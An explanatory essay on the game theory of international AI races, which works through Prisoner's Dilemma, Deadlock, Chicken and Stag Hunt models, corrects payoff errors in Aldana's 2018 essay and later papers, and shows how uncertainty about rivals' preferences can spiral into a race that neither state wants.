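# The AI coordination problem: how states' differing and uncertain preferences lead to AI races

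## The problem and the game theory needed to state it

The AI coordination problem is the difficulty states have in agreeing to limit the development of advanced artificial intelligence, and in keeping to those limits, when each would gain from being ahead and all would suffer from an accident. Writing on the problem mostly concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed people at nearly all of them. The first government to have such a system might gain a large military and economic lead. But a government that hurried might lose control of its system, which would harm other countries as well as its own.

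Governments that all fear such an accident may still fail to slow down together, for two separate reasons. First, their preferences may differ, since a government can fear the accident and still want the lead more. Second, they may be uncertain about each other's preferences. Even if every government prefers a common slowdown, each may doubt that its rivals do and race to avoid slowing down alone.

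Ehrik Aldana named the problem in 2018 in *A Theory of International AI Coordination*, an essay in the undergraduate journal Yale Review of International Studies. Its central concept is a "coordination regime", an arrangement between states that sets, monitors and enforces limits or safety standards for AI development. Aldana asks how to get as much coordination as possible despite the actors' "varying and uncertain preferences for coordination". Preferences vary because states rank the possible outcomes differently, and they are uncertain because no state can see another's ranking.

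Aldana chose the United States and China as the players, arguing that governments would eventually take charge of such an important technology and that these two countries had the largest economies, the most AI publications and the leading companies. Most later authors make the same choice. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, concede that the world has many powers but justify a two-player model by pointing to the extreme concentration of computing infrastructure and talent. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also models the race as a series of encounters between the United States and China. Both countries also have a motive to compete, since they regard AI as essential to geopolitical dominance, according to the London institute Chatham House. The two-player simplification leaves out other states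 and inaccurately treats each country as a single decision-maker.

### Payoffs, best replies and equilibria

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game has players, options for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of options. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome, taking everything into account. For example, a government's payoff from winning an AI race already accounts for its fear of an accident.

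In the simplest model each state has two options. It can hold back, which means keeping to joint limits on AI development, or it can race, which means developing as fast as possible outside them. That gives four outcomes, here from the point of view of one state:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The state holds back** | Both hold back | Only the rival races |
| **The state races** | Only the state races | Both race |

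A state's best reply is the option that serves it best given what the rival does. The state finds it by comparing its payoffs in the two cells of each column. If the same option is better in both columns, it is a dominant strategy, and the state need not consider what the rival will do. An equilibrium is an outcome in which each side is already playing its best reply to the other. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* explains that this outcome is stable because neither side can do better by changing its own choice. But even a stable outcome can be one that both states dislike, since leaving it would require both to change their choices at the same time.

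### Four ways to rank the outcomes

A state's actions depend on its preference for coordination, which is how it ranks the four cells. Aldana considers four rankings, each with a traditional name. In the table, 4 marks the best outcome and 1 the worst.

| Game | Only the state races | Both hold back | Both race | Only the rival races | Best reply if the rival holds back | Best reply if the rival races |
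|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Race | Race |
| Deadlock | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Race | Race |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Race | Hold back |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Hold back | Race |

In a **Prisoner's Dilemma**, two states building AI would both prefer joint limits to an open race, but each races because racing is its better option whatever the other does. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, includes a typical case in which the defence minister of a mid-sized state negotiates with a rival over autonomous weapons. If both sides sign and enforce a strict limit, they keep rough military parity with a lower risk of escalation. If only the minister's side presses ahead, it gets its best result, a decisive advantage in the air. If both press ahead, they spend heavily on a dangerous arms race, but knowing this gives the minister no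 reason to stop.

**Deadlock** swaps the two middle ranks of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each government most wants the lead and would rather race than accept mutual limits, so the two have nothing to negotiate. They behave exactly like two states in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but those states would both prefer mutual limits to the race.

People who disagree only about how dangerous a race is can disagree about whether it is a Deadlock or a dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which a player earns 2.4 per round for developing unsafely alone, 2 if both develop unsafely, 1 if both develop safely and 0.6 for being the only safe one. Each round taken alone is a Deadlock, but unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing the winnings. Over the whole game, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always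 unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping the loss. These amounts are equal when the risk of loss is 9/68, or about 13 per cent. Players facing a lower risk are right to prefer the race. If the risk is higher, both would gain from a deal, though unsafe play still pays better in any single round.

In **Chicken**, both states consider a race by both sides the worst outcome. Each government believes that two hurried AI programmes would end in disaster, but hopes to press on while the other gives way. In the equilibria, one state races and the other holds back, and each state wants to be the one that races. Aldana's example is a moment when both states have built a superintelligence, but neither has released it or knows whether it is safe. Aldana expects such moments to be rare because technology development offers repeated chances to coordinate.

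Chicken also arises in a model by economists and mathematicians at the research organisation RAND. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) judge the conditions for Chicken unrealistic, but this conclusion depends partly on how they set up the model. They assume that one country racing is enough to create the full danger of catastrophe, so a second racer adds none, whereas Chicken requires the second to add a great deal. The game therefore remains relevant for anyone who thinks two reckless programmes are much worse than one.

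The **Stag Hunt**, also called an assurance game or trust dilemma, takes its name from a story about two hunters. They can catch a stag together or a hare alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases hares goes hungry. Two states would be in this position if each feared uncontrolled AI so much that it preferred a mutual halt to winning the race, but preferred either outcome to halting alone. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), argue that the race to superintelligence has this structure, and that a state has no reason to build superintelligence if it believes its rival will not.

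Others disagree about which game the states are playing. Root starts from a Prisoner's Dilemma and adds other dangers later. Abraham and colleagues' model produces either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt-type game, depending on whether the gain from racing exceeds the loss from a catastrophe.

### Why a Stag Hunt does not solve itself

Aldana writes that in a Stag Hunt "the dominant strategy of both actors would be to cooperate". This is a mistake that matters for policy. A dominant strategy must be best against everything the rival might do, but a state that holds back while its rival races gets its worst outcome. The best reply in a Stag Hunt is to match the rival. The game therefore has two equilibria (leaving aside those in which players choose at random), one where both hold back and one where both race. The philosopher Brian Skyrms writes in *The Stag Hunt* that the rational choice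 depends on what one believes the other will choose.

Holding back is dominant in Harmony, which is a different game from the Stag Hunt. Aldana's numerical example of a Stag Hunt is actually a Harmony game. If the rival holds back, the first state in that example gets 0.19 by holding back and −4.81 by racing. If the rival races, it gets −4.91 by holding back and −10.1 by racing. The first state does better by holding back in both cases, and so does the second.

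How often Harmony could arise is debatable. Roussel and colleagues find a region of their model, Safe Harmony, where both states pause because catastrophe would be so harmful that neither gains anything by racing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, presents a simpler model in which Harmony appears only if building superintelligence is certain to end in catastrophe. In a Stag Hunt, persuading both states of the danger could make them want to stop, but each would still need grounds to think that the other will. A government that mistook a Stag Hunt for Harmony would think persuasion was enough.

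### Types and beliefs

A belief here is the probability that a state assigns to its rival holding back. In the model in *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026), each of two players privately knows how much it cares about the other's payoff. All a player needs to know about its opponent is the probability that the opponent will cooperate, which already accounts for the opponent's character and how that character shapes its choice.

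How that number affects a state's choice depends on which of the four rankings the state has. A state with Prisoner's Dilemma or Deadlock preferences is a *committed racer*, which races whatever the number is. A state with Stag Hunt preferences is a *conditional cooperator*, which holds back if it is confident enough that its rival will too. A state with Chicken preferences races if it is confident that its rival will hold back. How confident a conditional cooperator must be depends on the size of the payoffs, which a ranking from 1 to 4 does not show.

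A state that cannot observe a rival's preferences needs a way to model its uncertainty about them. The economist John Harsanyi supplied one in 1967. He gave each player a *type*, meaning its true preferences and whatever else it alone knows, and had the other players assign probabilities to its possible types. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes this as turning ignorance about the game into ignorance about a variable. For instance, a state can assign a 30 per cent probability to its rival being a committed racer and work out its best reply given that probability.

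A state's type can also describe what it would do after the race. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), one state is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Its type is whether it would then choose to violate the other state's sovereignty. The leading state knows its own type, but the other state does not.

These terms let us distinguish precisely between differing preferences and hidden ones. Suppose first that states have different preferences and know each other's. If a conditional cooperator faces a state with Prisoner's Dilemma preferences, it knows the other state will race, so it races too. If it faces a state with Chicken preferences, no combination of fixed choices is stable. When both hold back, the Chicken state is tempted to race. If it does, the conditional cooperator races in response, the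 Chicken state backs down, and the conditional cooperator then prefers to hold back again. Roussel and colleagues describe another mismatch, in which the leading state pauses out of fear of catastrophe and the one behind takes the chance to overtake it. In all these cases, the obstacle is at least one state's preferences, so removing it would require changing the gains and losses rather than providing better information.

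Suppose that both states are conditional cooperators but neither knows that the other is one. Each may race because it thinks the other is too likely to be a committed racer, and they end up in a race that each would have given up if the other had too. Worse, they learn little about each other from the race, because a frightened conditional cooperator acts the same way as a committed racer. A government that sees its rival building data centres at full speed cannot tell from this alone which type it faces.

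Aldana's definition of the problem covers this second case, but the essay's four models cover only varying preferences, not uncertain ones. They assume two actors with "perfect information about each other's preferences and behaviors" (game theorists would call information about preferences *complete* rather than perfect). Later work has the same gap. Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same information and the same view of the risks, and list private information among the extensions still to be made. Roussel and colleagues leave to future work what each state believes about how bad losing control would be and about the other state's view of this.

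In a Stag Hunt, two states could still race even if each knew for certain that the other liked mutual restraint best. If each expects the other to race, racing is its best response.

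## What makes a state prefer to hold back or to race

A state ranks the four outcomes by what it expects to gain and lose in each. Aldana's essay derives those expectations from a few estimates, such as how likely an AI project is to end well, so a reader can trace a state's choice back to its beliefs. But the model leaves out what a state loses by falling behind its rival, and without that loss, the model cannot produce a realistic Stag Hunt.

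### Building the payoffs

In Aldana's model, each state estimates the chance that an AI project will produce beneficial AI and the chance that it will produce harmful AI. It multiplies each chance by the size of the benefit or harm, then subtracts the expected harm from the expected benefit. It does this for development under the coordination regime and for a separate programme of its own. Under the regime it counts only its agreed share of the benefits. It counts the harm in full, because Aldana assumes that a catastrophe would strike both countries equally.

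Aldana's formulas are long, but three letters are enough to restate them:

- *r* is the value of the regime to the state: its share of the expected benefit, minus the expected harm.
- *u* is the net value of the state's own separate programme: the expected benefit minus the expected harm.
- *f* is the harm the state expects from its rival's separate programme.

The four payoffs are then:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
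|---|---|---|
| **The state holds back** | r | r − f |
| **The state races** | r + u | u − f |

A state that races alone gets both *r* and *u* because Aldana has in mind a state that cheats in secret, keeping its share of the regime's benefits while running a programme outside the rules.

In one of Aldana's examples, states A and B both value beneficial AI at 7 and put the harm from harmful AI at 17. Both think the regime has a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of doing harm. A would receive 30 per cent of the regime's benefits, so its *r* is 0.9 × 7 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 17, or 0.19. A thinks its own programme has a 50 per cent chance of success, so its *u* is 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 17, or −5. B would receive 70 per cent of the benefits and thinks its own programme has a 70 per cent chance of success, so its *r* is 2.71 and its *u* is −0.2. The states agree about the stakes, but their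 preferences differ because they give their own programmes different odds of success and would receive different shares of the regime's benefits.

If the rival holds back, racing adds *u* to a state's payoff, so the state races when *u* is positive. If the rival races, the state gets *r* − *f* by holding back and *u* − *f* by racing. The *f* cancels out, so the state races when *u* is greater than *r*. In this model, a rival's dangerous programme makes a state worse off but gives it no reason to start its own.

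For a regime that the state expects to do some good (*r* above zero), this gives four cases:

| Condition | Game |
|---|---|
| u is negative | Harmony |
| u is between 0 and r | Chicken |
| u is greater than r, and f is greater than u − r | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| u is greater than r, and f is less than u − r | Deadlock |

The harm from the rival's programme matters only in the last two rows, where it decides whether the state would welcome a deal.

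Aldana's Chicken example passes this test. Each state has an *r* of 3.6 and a *u* of 0.5, so it would race against a rival that held back and give way to one that raced. The Deadlock example also passes, apart from a misprint in the second state's payoff when both hold back, which should be 3.125, like the first state's, not 1.25. In that example a mutual race is worth 4.9 to each state. A state would need 68 per cent of the regime's benefits to value the regime as highly, so no division of the benefits would make both states prefer it to a race.

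The Prisoner's Dilemma example contains a more awkward error. The second state gets 3.2 if both hold back, 9 if it races alone and 0.8 if it holds back alone. Aldana's formulas give it 3.4 if both race, but the essay lists 2.6. If the other three numbers are right, this state slightly prefers a mutual race to both holding back, so it has the preferences of Deadlock.

### The missing loss from falling behind

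A state with Stag Hunt preferences holds back if its rival does, which requires *u* to be negative, and races if its rival races, which requires *u* to be greater than *r*. Both can be true only if *r* is also negative, meaning the state expects the regime to do more harm than good and to be worse than its own programme. Nobody would negotiate for such a regime. Aldana calls the example of A and B a Stag Hunt, but *r* is positive and *u* is negative for both states, so it is really Harmony.

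A state that holds back alone gets r − f, which is its full share of the regime's benefits minus the expected harm from its rival's programme. The problem is that this payoff includes no loss from letting the rival pull ahead, even though Aldana's essay elsewhere treats the first mover's advantage as decisive.

Call the missing loss *L*, and subtract it from the payoff for holding back alone. The state now races against a racing rival when *L* is greater than r − u. Two questions then settle which game it is in:

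| | Falling behind costs less than r − u | Falling behind costs more than r − u |
|---|---|---|
| **The state's own programme is worth having (u above 0)** | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma or Deadlock |
| **The state's own programme is not worth having (u below 0)** | Harmony | Stag Hunt |

For state A in the example, r − u is 5.19, of which 0.19 is the value of the regime and 5 is the damage A expects from its own AI programme. A would therefore not race just because the regime collapsed and left it with nothing. It would race only if falling behind were worse than running a programme it expects to do harm. Subordination to the winner might be that bad, but losing an export market would not be.

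Suppose that *L* is 8 for both states. The number is arbitrary, but it is large enough to change the game:

| | Both hold back | Only the state races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.19 | −4.81 | −10.10 | −12.91 |
| State B | 2.71 | 2.51 | −10.40 | −15.49 |

Both states now have true Stag Hunt preferences. The same correction turns Aldana's Chicken example into a Prisoner's Dilemma. With 8 subtracted, holding back alone is worth −8.9 and a mutual race is worth −4, so neither state holds back if the other races.

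Analysts disagree about how large the loss would be. Katzke and Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that if AI improved military power only gradually, rivals could build their own systems and stay roughly level. A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap that defeats the rival's nuclear deterrent. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence, and that other analysts think espionage would soon erase any lead. If they are right, *L* is small, and a government that fears its own programme can hold back without having to trust others much.

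### How much trust a state needs

Two amounts determine how confident a conditional cooperator must be that its rival will hold back. One is the loss that it avoids by racing if the rival races. The other is the gain that it makes by holding back if the rival holds back. The state should hold back when the chance of the rival holding back is at least

trust threshold = loss avoided ÷ (loss avoided + gain made).

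If its rival races, A is 2.81 better off racing (−10.10 rather than −12.91). If its rival holds back, A is 5 better off holding back too (0.19 rather than −4.81). A's trust threshold is therefore 2.81 ÷ (2.81 + 5), or about 36 per cent. For B the two amounts are 5.09 and 0.2, so its threshold is 5.09 ÷ (5.09 + 0.2), or about 96 per cent.

So A will hold back even if it thinks the rival will probably race, while B will hold back only if it is nearly certain that A will too. Yet both like mutual restraint best, and both would lose the same amount by falling behind. The difference comes mostly from B's confidence in its own programme. A programme with a benefit of 7 and a harm of 17 breaks even when its chance of doing harm is 7/24, or about 29 per cent. B puts its own chance at 30 per cent, so it expects to lose almost nothing by racing alone, and even a slight doubt that A will hold back is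 enough to make it race.

This suggests that persuasion would do most good by changing B's estimate of the risk. If B came to think that its programme had a 40 per cent chance of doing harm instead of 30, its threshold would fall from 96 to 51 per cent. Splitting the regime's benefits equally would raise B's threshold only slightly, from 96 to 97 per cent, and lower A's from 36 to 24 per cent. A's threshold depends heavily on *L*, the assumed loss from falling behind. It is 14 per cent if *L* is 6 and 75 per cent if *L* is 20.

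The example probably makes racing look better than it is, because it gives each racing state its full expected benefit and assumes that a racing state never falls behind. But Rendall and colleagues name losing as the first danger of a race, since at most one side can win. If each side had an even chance of winning, and the loser got no benefit and suffered the full *L*, racing would only halve the risk of falling behind. With *L* at 8, both states would again prefer to hold back whatever the rival did. Against a racing rival, A would race only if *L* were at least about 14, and B only if it were at least about 11. Aldana writes that harmful AI is most likely when both sides race and neglect safety, but the essay's examples use the same chances of harm whether one state races or two.

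The threshold also treats the rival's choice as fixed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which shares two authors with the later *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, rejects this assumption. It considers the objection that if a rival is racing, most of the danger exists whatever a state does. It replies that no rival is certain to race, and that a state which holds back makes its rival substantially less likely to do so. On this view, a state that races because it expects its rival to race can cause the rival to do so.

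If they are right, a state needs much less trust to hold back. Suppose that a rival would always notice a race and join it. Racing would then always lead to a mutual race, so a state need only compare a mutual race with the gamble of holding back. In the example with *L* at 8, A should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 21 per cent chance that B would then do the same. For B the figure is 28 per cent, down from 96. B needed near certainty before only because it could gain by racing while A held back. How much trust B needs therefore depends on how quickly A could detect a secret programme and catch up.

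### Which game is the real one

Supporters of a race often argue that if their own country does not build AGI, China will. The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calls this the usual reply to proposals to stop and traces it to the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. But the argument supports racing only when the rival races, and racing is the best reply to a racing rival in a Stag Hunt too. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a state must also want to race against a rival it knows is holding back (*u* > 0 in the terms used above).

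Whether *u* is positive depends on how much harm a state expects from its own programme. Writers make very different assumptions about this harm, which explains much of their disagreement over which game states are actually playing.

#### A contest for relative power

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) is mostly about the cost of checking the work of AI systems, but a short passage models the arms race as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which harm has no weight. Each state's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ measures the intensity of the rivalry. Safety work slows the growth of capability, so a state that pauses while its rival continues becomes less secure, and both states end up doing the minimum of safety work.

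The stated justification for the formula is that defeat by a stronger rival is an immediate danger, while loss of control lies in the future. But the formula omits loss of control altogether rather than discounting it as a future danger. In the formula, more capability therefore always means more security, whatever the rival does, which makes racing the best choice by construction.

Even then, the game need not be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a state reaches capability 10 by racing and 6 by holding back. If ψ is 0.5, each state's security is 5 in a mutual race and 3 in mutual restraint, so both prefer the race and the game is a Deadlock. If ψ is 1.5, the figures are −5 and −3, and both prefer restraint. In general, mutual restraint is better only when ψ is greater than 1, meaning that a state minds a gain in its rival's capability more than it values an equal gain in its own. Catalini and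 colleagues require only that ψ be positive. They say the world as a whole would be better off with more safety work, but that judgement depends on the danger that their security formula leaves out.

Adding the danger back into the analysis can change the result. Root finds that cumulative risks from misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend) and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

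#### A race that is not worth winning

Katzke and Futerman reach the opposite conclusion by starting from the same assumptions as the case for racing. These are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, know this and put their own survival first. They do not defend these assumptions, but argue that anyone who accepts them should also expect a race to be extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

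The first is war. If the leader's project threatens to disarm its rivals permanently, they have a reason to attack its data centres before it finishes. They may not attack if they do not grasp what is at stake, but then the leader has no need to race them. The leader can try to keep the project secret, though that would be hard with one this large. Or the rivals may hold off because they expect to win the race, in which case the leader has no safe margin.

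The second is loss of control. A decisive advantage requires a very rapid jump in capability, which leaves little time to work out how to control the system. And a system strong enough to defeat any army could also destroy the state that built it.

The third is the concentration of power at home. Whoever controlled such a system could overpower the rest of their own country, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect. Governments will not all give this danger equal weight, and a ruler who expected to control the system personally might count it as a benefit.

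The assumption that makes falling behind so harmful also makes the state's own programme dangerous, so *L* is large and *u* is negative. This is the Stag Hunt corner of the table.

*The Manhattan Trap* illustrates this with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint and 1 each for a mutual race. Read in the usual way, its table gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to one that races alone. This would make holding back best in every case, the same error as Aldana's. It is clear from the text that these two numbers should be swapped. A state then gains 1 by racing if the other races and 8 by holding back if the other holds back, so the trust threshold is 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

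Katzke and Futerman conclude from the wide gap between the two equilibria that checks on an agreement could be "far from perfect" and still support it. This does not follow from their numbers, because the threshold also depends on how bad it is to be the only state to hold back. They say that a state at the mercy of its enemy is in the worst position possible. If that outcome is worth −100 instead of 0, the threshold rises from 11 to 93 per cent. If a mutual race is nearly as bad, at −99, the threshold falls back to 11 per cent. Their optimism is therefore justified only if a mutual race is almost as bad as holding back alone.

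The threshold is much higher in another of the paper's examples, in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it refrains, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival will build. It would refrain only if it were at least 90 per cent confident that China would also refrain.

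#### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues treat the harm as a variable and calculate how large it must be before a self-interested state stops racing. They set the value of winning safely at 1. Losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when *W* is 1. *C* is the harm from losing control, which both states suffer no matter which one is responsible. A *C* of 3 means losing control would be three times as bad as winning safely is good.

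Pausing is perfectly safe, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. A state's chance of winning depends on its lead in capability divided by σ, which measures how much luck matters. Racing improves that chance as much as adding 0.15 to the lead would. If two equal states both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If one of them races and σ is 0.1, its chance rises to 82 per cent.

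The authors derive two cut-off values of *C* for each state. Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, let *s* be the racer's chance of avoiding catastrophe (0.85), and let *k* be (1 − s) ÷ σ. Then:

- the state pauses if its rival pauses when C is at least W(1 − e^−k)q ÷ (1 − s) − 1;
- the state pauses even if its rival races when C is at least sW(e^k − 1)q ÷ (1 − s) − 1.

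For two equal states with σ at 0.1 and everything going to the winner, the cut-offs are about 1.59 and 8.86. Between them the game is one of trust, and the payoffs give a trust threshold for each value of *C*. The paper does not calculate these figures, but they follow from its formulas:

| Cost of losing control (C) | What each state does |
|---|---|
| Below 1.59 | Races whatever the rival does |
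| 2 | Holds back if at least 79% confident in the rival |
| 3 | Holds back if at least 48% confident |
| 5 | Holds back if at least 20% confident |
| Above 8.86 | Holds back whatever the rival does |

This model therefore covers both sides of the dispute. Governments will race if they think the harm from an accident would only slightly exceed the benefit of winning. If they think the harm would be several times greater, they need some trust to hold back, and less of it as their fear grows. A smaller prize also makes holding back more likely. If *W* is 0.7, the cut-offs fall to 0.81 and 5.91.

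States with unequal capabilities have different cut-offs. If the gap gives the leader a 73 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice, the leader will join a mutual pause once *C* reaches 0.39, but the state behind will do so only once it reaches 2.79. Between those values, the two may want different things even if they agree about the danger, because the leader expects to win without taking risks and its rival does not.

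Several assumptions limit how far these numbers apply to a real moratorium. One of the two states always wins, even when both pause, so a pause here means slower development that still ends in superintelligence. The model also treats a pause as perfectly safe, which nobody can promise. In the model, a higher σ favours a pause because it makes extra speed less useful. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but their model has no outcome in which it proves impossible. The states also choose only once, so they cannot react to each other, and the contest ends when the first system appears.

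The 15 per cent risk is also a judgement. It is based partly on a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Those answers concern AI in general, whereas the model's figure should cover only the extra danger from racing instead of pausing, which could be much smaller. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

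Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, citing the open letters of 2023, the declaration 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the safety institutes that followed. But *C* measures the harm relative to the prize, and hopes for the prize have grown too. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. If both have grown in proportion, *C* may be no higher than before.

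## How doubt about a rival can start a race that neither side wants

A conditional cooperator holds back only if its confidence that its rival will hold back reaches its trust threshold. If the rival is also a conditional cooperator, its choice depends on how far it trusts the first state, so each side's doubt gives the other a reason to doubt. Under some conditions, even a small chance that the rival is a committed racer can make a race certain between two states that both wanted restraint. Strategists worked out this argument for wars and weapons long before anyone applied it to AI.

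### The fear of being attacked first

In a paper for RAND, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two sides that both prefer peace could reason their way into attacking each other. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, or because he thinks the householder expects him to. Schelling ends the chain of thought with "so he thinks we shall; so he will; so we must". He suspected a "multiplier" effect, in which a temptation too small to cause an attack grows as each side adds the other's fear to its own.

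When Schelling tried to derive this effect from rational choice, it did not appear. In his example, which is a Stag Hunt, each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0 and being caught by surprise at −0.5. Each side also has a known chance of attacking when it should not, perhaps by accident or out of irrationality. If that chance is 20 per cent on both sides, choosing peace is worth 0.64 to each and choosing to attack is worth 0.4, so neither attacks on purpose. If it is 80 per cent, the values are 0.04 and 0.1, and both attack. War becomes certain once the chance passes 50 per cent. Below that level, fear does not add to the original chance of a mistaken attack, because each side can see that this chance is too small to make the other strike in self-defence.

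Schelling got the spiral back by assuming that the two sides might shoot out of nervousness rather than calculation, or might rely on a warning system that makes mistakes. A government that fears an attack more will order its forces to respond to weaker evidence. This makes a false alarm more likely, so the other government has reason to do the same. But Schelling's two sides each know exactly how dangerous the other is. States that have to guess at each other's preferences can enter a spiral even if they are calm and their warning systems work.

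### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis described this kind of fear among states in general. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) observes that even voicing doubts can do harm in a Stag Hunt, because a hunter who says he suspects the others gives them a reason to suspect him.

Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, a problem Jervis calls the *security dilemma*. A householder can put bars on the windows without worrying honest neighbours, but the navy Britain built to protect its shipping could also threaten any country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies. An AI programme creates the same dilemma if the system that protects one country's networks could also break into another's.

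Leaders who overlook this can mistake a rival's fear for guilt. Jervis gives the example of Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, who told the Senate in 1949 that only a country planning aggression had anything to fear from the NATO treaty. On that view, a Soviet objection to the treaty was evidence of Soviet aggression. Leaders can also leave mutual restraint out of their plans. A 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did, and favoured building. Jervis notes that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

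Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but a vulnerable one has to react to the first ambiguous sign. He adds that even a government that sincerely wants restraint cannot bind its successors, so its rivals must also guess what later leaders will want, which no amount of present information can settle.

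### How the spiral spreads

If both sides knew they were in a Stag Hunt, rational leaders should be able to agree to stop. Jervis attributed the spiral partly to leaders not understanding it. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that even leaders who understand it perfectly can be caught in it if they are unsure of each other's preferences.

In their model two states choose at the same time. Each has a cost of racing, *c*, which only it knows. A state that races alone gains *m*, and one that holds back alone loses *d*:

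| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The state holds back** | 0 | −d |
| **The state races** | m − c | −c |

In Baliga and Sjöström's model of an arms race, *c* includes money, moral reluctance and the value of whatever else the government could have done with its resources. In an AI race, it would also include the harm the government expects from hurrying its own programme.

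Let *p* be the chance that the rival races. Holding back is then worth −pd on average, and racing is worth (1 − p)m − c. The state races when

c ≤ pd + (1 − p)m.

A state whose cost is below *m* races even if *p* is zero, so it is a committed racer with Prisoner's Dilemma preferences. A state whose cost is between *m* and *d* is a conditional cooperator, and its trust threshold is (d − c) ÷ (d − m). Both kinds prefer mutual restraint, worth 0, to a mutual race, worth −c.

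Some invented numbers show how the fear spreads. Let *d* be 10 and *m* be 0.9, and suppose that each state thinks its rival's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 9. Committed racers, with costs below 0.9, then make up 10 per cent of the possible types. A state might find a 90 per cent chance of facing a conditional cooperator reassuring. But if its own cost is 1.5, it can expect −1 from holding back and −0.69 from racing, so it races. The same is true of every type with a cost of up to 1.81, which means that 20 per cent of types race and not 10. Each state can work this out about the other, so it has to plan for a 20 per cent risk. That risk brings in more types, and the calculation starts again:

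| Chance that the rival races | Highest cost at which racing pays | Share of types that race |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 10% |
| 10% | 1.81 | 20% |
| 20% | 2.73 | 30% |
| 30% | 3.66 | 41% |
| 41% | 4.60 | 51% |
| 51% | 5.55 | 62% |
| 62% | 6.51 | 72% |
| 72% | 7.49 | 83% |
| 83% | 8.47 | 94% |
| 94% | 9.46 | 100% |

In the end every type of state races, even one that loses almost 9 by racing, because it would lose 10 if it held back alone. The average state loses 4.5, whereas neither state would have lost anything if both had held back.

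The rows are steps in an argument, not years of an arms race, so two governments could go through all of them before either had built anything. Neither government has to think its rival is aggressive. When the race begins, each still believes there is a 90 per cent chance that the other is a conditional cooperator racing out of fear.

Making committed racers rarer does not prevent this race. If *m* is only 0.09, they make up 1 per cent of types, but the share that races still climbs to 100 per cent in about 25 steps. All types could hold back in equilibrium only if *m* were exactly zero.

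### Why the spread of preferences decides the result

Baliga and Sjöström's condition for a race to be the only equilibrium uses F(c), the share of types whose cost is *c* or less. They call it the multiplier condition:

F(c) × d ≥ c, for every possible c.

Consider a state with a cost of 4.5 in the example. Half of all types have lower costs. If all of those race, the state can expect to lose 5 (half of 10) by holding back, which is more than its cost of racing. So it races too, which adds to the fears of types with slightly higher costs. The condition requires this to be true of every type. When costs are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, it is true if *d* is at least that maximum.

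If costs are instead spread evenly from 0 to 20, a state with a cost of 4.5 has only 22.5 per cent of types below it. Even if all of them raced, it would lose just 2.25 by holding back, so it holds back. Committed racers are now 4.5 per cent of types, and the share that races rises to 6.5, 7.5 and 7.9 per cent before stopping at about 8. Panic cannot keep a race going either. If each state began by assuming that its rival would certainly race, only half of all types would want to race in response. Once states expected this, the share would fall to 27 per cent, then 17, and eventually to the same 8 per cent.

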